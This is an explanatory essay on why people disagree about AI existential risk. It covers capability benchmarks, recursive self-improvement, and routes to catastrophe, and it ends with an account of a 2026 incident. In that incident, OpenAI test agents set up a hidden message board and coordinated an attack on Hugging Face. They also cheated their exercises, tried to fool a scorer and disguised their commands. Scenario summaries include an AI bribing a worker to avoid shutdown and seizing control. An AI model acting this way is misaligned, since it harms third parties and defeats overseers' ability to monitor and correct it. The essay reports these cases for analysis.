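Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks cause harm. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but email filters and secure browsers can block many frauds whoever wrote them. Suppliers can screen orders for biological materials, and hospitals, schools and power companies can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. Software that finds security flaws far faster than unaided people has been freely available for years, and defenders came to rely on it. They say, though, that many poorly defended organisations will be at real risk during the change.

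Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about safety. He thinks AI is unusual because it develops dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee, and that this could justify preventing companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that supporters of such restrictions need to say where they would stop, because keeping AI scarce would require ever more control over what people can research and publish.

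The two approaches conflict most over openly released models. Open release gives more people the means to defend themselves and stops a few companies from controlling AI, but it could make a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open release cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course will be difficult, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

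### Theory and base rates

A person can also doubt rapid extinction because of its base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. No technology has ever wiped out humanity. Thorstad makes a related point about the intelligence explosion, arguing that claims with a low initial probability need very strong evidence.

Suppose someone starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will cause extinction within a few decades. She then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if AI will cause extinction in that time as if it won't. Her estimate should rise to about 2%. To reach 50%, she would need evidence that is about 1,000 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't.

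Long arguments make this harder, since ten steps that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all being true. Past mistakes also give us reason to be cautious. The organisers of a 1956 AI conference at Dartmouth hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards general AI in two months. In 1960, researchers extrapolated population growth and got an infinite world population by 2026.

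Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, takes an extreme version of this view. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, recorded after the Hugging Face break-in, he ranks human extinction from AI alongside an alien invasion. Yet he has argued that something like AGI may already exist, and he does not think AI is weak.

It is hard to decide which past cases are similar to AI. Extinction looks very unlikely if we compare AI with earlier technologies, but history is less reassuring, at least about keeping control, if we compare it with the arrival of a much more powerful group of people. Our survival so far is also biased evidence, because nobody would be here to observe it if humanity had died out. The argument from past cases is weaker against gradual disempowerment, since people have often lost political influence.

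Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no useful set of past cases for estimating AI risk, so published probabilities are personal judgements. If so, low estimates are as poorly supported as high ones. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and more research could tell us. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. But it would have been a mistake to treat the risk as zero before those measurements.

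### If superintelligence arrived

Two people can both put the existential risk from superintelligence at 1% for different reasons. One might think superintelligence has a 2% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. The other might think it has a 50% chance of arriving but would then have only a 2% chance of killing everyone. If it arrived, the first person's estimate of the risk would rise to 50% and the second's to 2%.

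Brookings is close to the first position. It calls developing superintelligence "extremely risky" without progress on alignment, and is reassuring only because it thinks superintelligence is remote. Anyone who relies on that argument should become much more worried if AI gets close to superintelligence.

LeCun has other reasons for optimism. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. LeCun argued there that personal AI assistants would block manipulation by other AI systems, that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. These arguments could still hold if AI became superintelligent gradually and many people had access to it. The paper finds that LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction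 as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

Thorstad's argument would depend on how quickly superintelligence arrived. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few months, he would have been wrong about growth, though he could still dispute that the AI would have dangerous goals. If this took many decades, his argument would be unaffected. Superintelligence might not change Kaplan's estimate much, since he does not base it on AI being weak.

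Narayanan and Kapoor would probably first ask what power people had given the system. But in their guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. They also describe their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so someone could accept it as the most likely future and still think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe.

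## How capable AI can become and how much power that brings

The four positions differ first on whether AI will outdo humans at every kind of cognitive work, how far it could surpass them, and how much control over the world each further gain would bring. Someone who expects AI to become far better than people at everything may still see little danger if she thinks the extra ability would bring little extra power. Another person may be very worried even though she expects AI to stall near the human level, because she agrees with Karnofsky that a few hundred million such systems could defeat us.

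### Recent measurements

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes half the time. In the figures METR (2026) published in January, it rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the overall rise.

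METR can no longer measure the strongest systems well because it has too few tasks that are hard enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less. The newer set has more long tasks, but METR still regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable. When a system completes nearly every task, its few failures reveal little about its limit. Better measurements would need tasks that take skilled people days or weeks, and METR would have to find people to do them for comparison. METR also leaves out some models because it lacks capacity, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a model's absence from the chart does not mean it did badly.

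*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. According to the post, growth will slow once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, takes up a sizeable part of developers' computing budgets, because they can't then keep increasing its share so quickly. METR's current tasks are too easy to show whether this slowdown has begun.

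Even a reliable time horizon would be an incomplete measure of AI capability. The tasks are mostly in software and have results that are easy to score, and a system that finishes half of them is far from dependable.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

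Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. The standard harness does not favour any company. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The lower score is better for comparing models, but the higher one may be a better guide to risk, since anyone who uses a model can also give it good software.

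ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and learning a game with quick feedback is much easier than learning to run a hospital. But many researchers who doubted in 2025 that current methods would lead to general intelligence were worried about how AI copes with new situations. They now have to explain a rise in scores from under 1% to over 60% in about six months.

### Forecasts of AGI

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

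Under this definition, AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that beat nearly all programmers, chemists and lawyers but was a mediocre therapist would not count. Carlsmith's argument requires only that AI beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, so a person could accept 2050 as the date for AGI and still expect dangerous systems decades earlier. The institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

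In a post reported by Common Dreams, Alexandr Wang of Meta said that upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. He warned that people might lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

It is hard to know what "1,000 times smarter" would mean. Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued about this in the autumn of 2026, after Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI risk. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considers such debates a spectator sport, but he repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous" and explained why. Alexander answered with his own open letter, and Pinker replied at much greater length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

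Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity. He thinks of it as a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others. Robbins (2026) sides with him on this point, asking "Smarter at what?" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand.

Alexander replies that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and other animals. AI systems show it too. Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores across subjects as different as grammar, trivia and software engineering.

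Alexander also compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 spoof paper in which Ben Garfinkel and others argued that machines could never become larger than people, because things can be big in some ways and small in others. Alexander argues that words like "big" and "smart" are vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones, so a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

That is a good answer to anyone who says we can never call one mind smarter than another. It works less well against *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, which accepts that tests produce scores but denies that this puts intelligence on a scale with equal steps. The essay criticises the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner for comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then extending the line to AGI by 2027. Children go through those stages in order, but nobody has shown that the stages mark distances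 along a single line.

Alexander's argument does not depend on equal steps, though. If AI keeps getting better at nearly everything, it will eventually surpass people, whatever units we use. He accepts that AI is currently much better at some things than at others and that progress will level off at some point, but he sees no reason why it should level off just below human ability. Unless Wang's figure has units, it is of very little use for judging how dangerous such a system would be.

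The correlations among AI systems may be weaker evidence than Alexander thinks. Each generation has had more computing power, more data, and often more training in the skills that benchmarks test, so scores on different benchmarks could rise together even if the skills had little in common. Alexander also says that AI often improves at things nobody specifically trained it to do, which is better evidence that the skills are related.

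Pinker and Alexander have disagreed about this for years. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that in 2022 he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker and Gary Marcus were more impressed by its blunders. For example, GPT-3 failed to add a third trophy to the two already on a table, a task GPT-4 could do easily. Alexander says Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI would get much better than it already was. Pinker admits that he underestimated language models, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his open letter.

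Pinker's view would gain support if the next few models became much better at mathematics and programming, which developers train directly, but hardly improved at negotiating or managing a long project. If they kept getting better at skills nobody had trained them in, especially ones where success takes months to judge, that would be hard to explain on his view.

### AI research done by AI

How far AI goes beyond the human level may depend on whether it can speed up its own development. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a laboratory of people, AI agents and automated tests could also improve recursively, even if no single program rewrites itself, as long as the improvements from one round help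 with the next.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test. Each system has to help build a successor that can make a similar improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and these gains have to continue from one system to the next. But progress can speed up even if systems fail this test. If an improvement takes twice as much work as the last one, but people and machines work four times as fast, it will arrive in half the time. A large population of AI researchers could achieve that speedup by working in parallel and sharing what they found. Thorstad's evidence that research gets harder therefore does not by itself rule out faster progress.

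In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when a loop of AI improving AI would grow and when it would fade. They ask whether AI could sustain an acceleration in its own progress without more outside inputs, such as human researchers or chips. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as AI capability becoming infinite in a finite time.

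Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers find ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. Measured by the computing power needed to match GPT-2, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Suppose that efficiency doubles while the number of researchers and chips stays the same. If the amount of improvement each month also doubles, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If the monthly improvement triples, growth speeds up, but if it rises by only 50%, growth slows down and the feedback loop gradually fades.

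Better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They may make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, so that it can help more with the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1.

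For example, the direct effect might be 0.4. If a 1% gain in efficiency raised AI capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raised research output by 0.8%, the total would be 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, and growth would slow. If AI became twice as useful for research, the total would be 1.2 and growth would speed up. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, so whether growth speeds up depends on how much AI adds.

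Even if AI did all the research, the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them. Good was therefore wrong to think that an explosion would unquestionably follow.

### Why the loop might fade

These effects can weaken as AI improves. If AI can do everything in a research project except choose good questions, the project will have to wait for a person to choose them. A shortage of chips may also limit research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI agents had ten times as many ideas but no more chips to test them on, most of the ideas would have to wait.

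Some work also has to happen in sequence, because when one experiment depends on the result of another, adding researchers does not let them run both at once. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI report in which Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argues that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion even after AI has taken over research and development.

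Progress could also come in spurts. AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. But code that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency can at most double in speed. Once these gains run out, progress would depend on harder problems, such as designing new kinds of model, where AI might help less. A year of very rapid improvement would therefore not be strong evidence that the next year would be as fast.

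Money could keep the loop going, because better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic version of this loop to be slower than the one inside the laboratories, but individual AI companies already benefit from it.

### How strong the loop is now

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for AI's acceleration of that research to sustain itself. They put the actual gain at around 9% since coding agents came out, but this is a rough figure based on how much AI reportedly helps engineers, and it could easily be wrong. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would multiply productivity by about four, while a 9% gain would multiply it by about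 2.4. They conclude that the feedback loop is probably not strong enough yet, but that it has been getting stronger and could become self-sustaining in the near future.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures suggest rapid change. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise this work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announces an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still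 needed human intervention.

People outside the companies cannot easily check these figures, and none of them measures how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 35% faster. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish AI that helps with research from a reliable process in which AI makes most of the improvements with little human direction.

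*Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, cited the possibility that AI will soon improve itself without human help as a reason to slow down. Companies have an interest in appearing to be ahead of their rivals, but a desire to attract customers would not easily explain on its own why he would argue for slowing down.

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A chip shortage would also be informative, because algorithmic progress has so far depended on a growing supply of computing power. If that growth slowed and AI kept improving just as fast, Thorstad's position would be much harder to defend. If AI progress slowed too, the feedback loop would look weak, and people who expect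 an explosion should become less confident.

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. AI could become far better than people at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at other easily checked work such as much of mathematics and programming, while improving little at work where good training data is scarce. This unevenness might limit AI's effect on the economy. It would do less to limit security risks, because hacking relies heavily on programming and attackers can often tell quickly whether an attack has worked.

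### How much power extra ability brings

In some activities, extra intelligence soon stops helping. Even a genius can't beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. Hanania's *Pinker on alignment and intelligence* applies this idea, known as diminishing returns to intelligence, to AI alignment. How far it reassures us depends on how much better than the best humans an AI could be at the activities that bring power, such as war, politics and science.

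Pinker emphasises one limit, the need for experiments. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter who designed it. A more intelligent system could choose better experiments, run many at once and learn more from published results. It would probably need fewer experiments than we do, but it would still need some.

This limit matters more for some threats than for others. The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story starts a pandemic and builds microscopic factories, both of which would probably take a lot of laboratory work. An AI that attacks computer systems can instead run its experiments on copies of the software, thousands of times an hour. Pinker's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt a sudden takeover through new biology or nanotechnology than to doubt one that starts with hacking.

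Some systems are also hard for anyone to predict. In weather forecasting, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a forecast by only about 20 days. If politics and war are similar, even a superintelligence could not plan a takeover years ahead and expect every step to work.

An AI might not need to predict events to gain an advantage over people, who would face the same uncertainty. A general who reacts faster than the enemy can win a battle that neither side could have predicted. Unpredictability is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which the AI foresees everything, but it does not protect us from an AI that adjusts its plans as events unfold.

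Power also depends on resources and other people's consent. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who obey him, and an AI in a data centre needs people to supply electricity and replace broken chips. The most intelligent people are rarely the most powerful. An AI much cleverer than any politician might still have little power if nobody would give it money, machines or authority.

But people might give it all of these willingly. In *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then spends a few months covering the land around human settlements with factories and solar panels. By mid-2030 people are in its way, and it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker begins his November reply with this story, under the heading "Really? Really?" When the authors published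 the forecast, they considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. If 2027 passes quietly, that will count against the scenario, but not very strongly.

Pinker is right that the story needs a long series of things to go right for the AI. But it answers the point about consent, because people cooperate with the AI for as long as it needs them. Consent protects people only while they can withdraw it, and withdrawing it would have little effect once machines ran the factories and power stations without them. How soon that could happen depends partly on how quickly organisations adopt AI.

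According to the Chinese report, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. So he accepts that AI can give people, and perhaps AI agents, the power to do serious damage. He and Alexander disagree about whether that power could grow large enough to end humanity.

If AI began to design drugs or materials that nearly always worked at the first attempt, the need for experiments would seem to limit AI less than Pinker supposes. If much more capable models still needed about as many rounds of testing as human scientists do, Alexander should worry less about sudden leaps in technology.

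The clearest evidence about power would be how long AI agents could keep control of something after people tried to take it back. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. If later agents held on to servers or money for months while skilled people tried to remove them, it would be hard to maintain that intelligence without resources or consent brings little power. If people kept regaining control quickly as AI became more capable, that would support that view. A long period without incidents would be harder to interpret, because Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at judging which attempts would get them caught.

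## Which route to catastrophe is most likely

Two people who agree about how capable AI will become can still expect different catastrophes. One might fear a system that escapes human control, and the other a terrorist who uses an obedient system to design a virus. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry about two broad paths: humans weaponising extremely powerful AI and humans losing control of it. But Jacob Coxon, who had warned of extinction when he resigned from Anthropic, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*.

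### Five routes compared

Only the two takeover routes need misaligned AI. The other three could happen even if every AI system did what its users asked.

| Route | Least capability needed | Needs misalignment? | Speed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | Far above the best humans, with a decisive lead | Yes | Days to years | Perhaps none, if the system hides its aims |
| Many systems | About human level at work that brings power, in large numbers | Yes | Years, with a possibly sudden end | Probably smaller failures first |
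| Gradual disempowerment | Able to replace most workers cheaply | No | Years to decades | Plenty, but no obvious moment to act |
| Deliberate misuse | Expert help with one very destructive technology | No | Weeks to months after an attack begins | Perhaps failed attempts, perhaps none |
| AI-driven war | Good enough for governments to let it direct weapons | No | Hours to months once fighting starts | Rising tension, then very little time |

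These are rough judgements, but they suggest how the main danger changes with capability. Someone who expects AI to stall well below the human level should worry mostly about misuse and war, since weaker AI is enough for both. If AI reaches roughly human level and becomes cheap, takeover by many systems and gradual disempowerment become possible as well. Superintelligence also makes takeover by a single system possible, and anyone who expects alignment to fail will probably consider that the largest risk.

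The routes that need less capability remain as AI improves, though some may become less dangerous. An aligned superintelligence might be very good at stopping pandemics, for example. A route can also be possible with weak AI but unlikely. Catastrophic misuse requires someone who wants to kill a large part of humanity, and few people do.

The table leaves out some possibilities. For example, a small group could use obedient AI to rule everyone else permanently, which would disempower nearly all of humanity without war or misalignment.

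### How researchers divided the risk in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. They sent the survey to 135 people in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and 75 replied. Respondents divided their probability among five scenarios and an "other" option:

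- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **Influence-seeking systems:** many AIs learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically, as in the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence. This is the first part of Christiano's essay.
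- **War:** developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes a catastrophe that would not have happened without them.
- **Misuse:** one or more actors deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.

The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Most individual researchers did not think the routes were about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. For each scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

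The median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI a total of 50%, although the medians for the individual scenarios add up to less than 40%. This can happen when respondents disagree about which scenario is most likely. Suppose three researchers each give 80% to a different scenario and 5% to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is 5%, but each researcher's total is 90%.

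About 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since starting work in the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents may simply have come to think something else would happen first.

The question was ambiguous in a way that particularly affects the figure for war. A commenter noticed that it seemed to include a nuclear war that AI had no part in starting, if a well-designed AI could have prevented it. Clarke and colleagues had meant to include such cases but admitted that the instructions were unclear, and one respondent remembered not knowing whether to count them.

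The survey also took the catastrophe as given and let each respondent assume any level of AI capability. A researcher might put the risk from misuse at 6%, and think that superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving and a 90% chance of taking over if it does. Her risk from superintelligence is then 4.5%, so she would call misuse the more likely cause. If she raised the chance of arrival to 50%, her risk from superintelligence would be 45%, and she would change her answer without having learned anything new about either threat. Part of the disagreement in the survey may therefore have been about capability.

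### Who, if anyone, intends to kill

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the ways in which AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. They first ask whether anyone intended to kill. If someone did, they ask whether the intention belonged to a state, another institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI. Any omnicide must fit at least one of the five resulting categories, and one that fits several goes into the earliest on the list. They tell a story for each:

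- **No intent:** robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber people as workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve.
- **States:** countries rely on robots instead of trade, so they have less to lose from fighting each other. They give drone fleets fixed rules for when to retaliate, and a series of automatic counterattacks becomes a world war.
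- **Institutions:** robotics companies with their own armed fleets fight their governments. One company releases a pathogen after vaccinating its staff, hoping to bargain with the vaccine, but the bargaining fails.
- **Individuals:** people who want humanity to end rehearse a worldwide attack in a realistic simulation until they have removed the mistakes that would normally ruin such a plan.
- **AI:** an AI that runs a social media feed wants to avoid shutdown. It bribes a worker to steal a more general system, and the two take control of the internet. Many people die in a war over whether to accept their rule, and the AIs later use the survivors as raw material.

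An attack meant to kill only some people counts as intentional if it ends up killing nearly everyone. Wars that grow far beyond anyone's plans therefore fall into the same category as deliberate extermination, though preventing them would take quite different measures. The boundary is also blurred in the story of a catastrophe without intent, because its machines kill violent protesters as pests, which seems fairly intentional.

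Only one of the five categories needs an AI that intends to kill, but that does not mean the other four are more likely in total. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and any category could be split into more. Their scheme is more useful for finding gaps in arguments. Someone who thinks aligning AI would remove the danger, for example, has to explain what would prevent the scenarios involving states, companies and terrorists. The scheme covers only killing, so it leaves out disempowerment that people survive and, as Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge, extinction through falling birth rates.

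### Misuse and war

AI makes misuse more dangerous mainly by increasing the number of people who could carry out an attack. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy humanity, about 800 people would want to. Nearly all of them presumably lack the skill, money or equipment to do it. An AI that could replace a team of specialists would remove some of these obstacles, and only one of the 800 would need to succeed.

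There is some evidence that people ask AI for dangerous help. Gulf News reports that Anthropic blocked a request for Claude's help with a research proposal that involved making the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Such work can also lead to better vaccines, so the person may have had good intentions. The case shows how hard it is for a company to tell legitimate requests from malicious ones, but it is weak evidence of how many people are planning attacks.

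A terrorist with instructions still has to make the pathogen and release it, and suppliers, laboratories and police have chances to stop that. These defences work whether or not the AI involved has goals of its own.

War is different because governments already have the weapons. AI could make a war more likely by giving leaders false information or by making them think they could win quickly. It could also make a war harder to stop. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, leaders who want to withdraw their automatic threats fear that voters will think them weak. The story's drones follow their orders throughout, so research on making AI obedient would not have helped.

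Researchers at RAND, a think tank that has studied nuclear strategy since the Cold War, concluded in 2025 that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because the command systems have strict safeguards. They said this could change if governments built AI into the chain of nuclear decisions, or if an AI gained unauthorised access to the command systems.

### Why killing everyone is hard

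The same RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether AI could kill every human if it tried, but did not estimate how likely an AI was to try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change.

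They think nuclear weapons probably would not kill everyone. The nine nuclear-armed states have just over 12,000 warheads, which is too few to target everyone directly or to irradiate all the world's farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Pathogens are more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Killing 99.9999% would leave about 8,000. The team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone it infected, but that infecting communities that had isolated themselves would be harder.

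Ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause human extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise this production without anyone stopping it.

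Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail to kill everyone unless it had all of the following:

- The objective of causing extinction.
- Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
- The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- The ability to keep going without people, because it would have to finish the job after society collapsed.

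Vermeer and colleagues thought it plausible that somebody could create such an AI, perhaps by accident. Their original hypothesis therefore did not fully hold, though Vermeer stresses that every scenario would be immensely difficult and none could happen by mistake.

The last condition makes it hard for misuse to cause extinction. Terrorists who released a pathogen might die in the pandemic, and even if they lived, they would have trouble hunting down survivors in remote places. An AI with its own power stations and robots could take as long as it needed. Someone who counts only extinction should therefore give misuse less weight relative to AI takeover than someone who also counts the permanent collapse of civilisation.

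The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* criticises the study for giving no reason why a very intelligent AI would limit itself to the three methods examined. Its more important objection is that an AI could take control first and kill people later, by any method and over any length of time. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its count killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, about 0.01%, and led the country to surrender.

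This is a strong objection to using the study as an estimate of existential risk, because permanent disempowerment requires far fewer deaths than extinction. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would need a comparable way to enforce its demands. The Dutch were also freed five years later because other countries kept fighting, whereas an AI would have to defeat everyone who might intervene.

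The objection about unknown methods is harder to assess. A commenter on the Observatory's post asked for an example of a strategy that RAND had missed. People who expect a superintelligence to find one can fairly reply that they are not clever enough to describe it, but that gives a sceptic no way to check the claim. The claim also matters much less for AI near the human level.

### The agent incidents of 2026

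The most detailed evidence about misaligned behaviour comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did.

OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. The test designers estimated that 30–40% of the exercises were impossible, and agents given one of these began looking for ways to cheat. One found that it could leave messages for the others in software they all used to install packages. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them used this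 as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any exercise. They did not rely on this method because they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not running that check, so submitting the answers would have worked. The agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer they imagined, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about it.

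The agents' cooperation is the most important finding for the route to catastrophe through many AI systems. Some agents did things likely to make them fail their own exercises in order to learn something useful to the group. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, though they recognised that it was outside their task. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AIs could coordinate against people's wishes, and here about 700 agents did so though no one had planned it.

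But about 95% of these agents were copies of one experimental OpenAI model, nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they were trying to pass the same kind of test. Their cooperation is good evidence that copies of one system can work together, but much weaker evidence that systems from rival companies with different goals would. Some agents may also have treated messages from others as legitimate instructions. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not examine whether this training explained their behaviour.

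The agents also tried to falsify their records. In about 7% of them, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the examples METR found were small, fairly obvious tests in which the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. But the technique would also work on human investigators, and METR could not rule out better-hidden examples.

People had some warning on 4 July, when heavy use by agents caused the shared software to fail. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with a flaw that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the installation, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted testing on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day. This fits Carlsmith's worry that people may notice a problem and still not solve it.

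METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. It also had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch them lying, but it is not confident that it would have.

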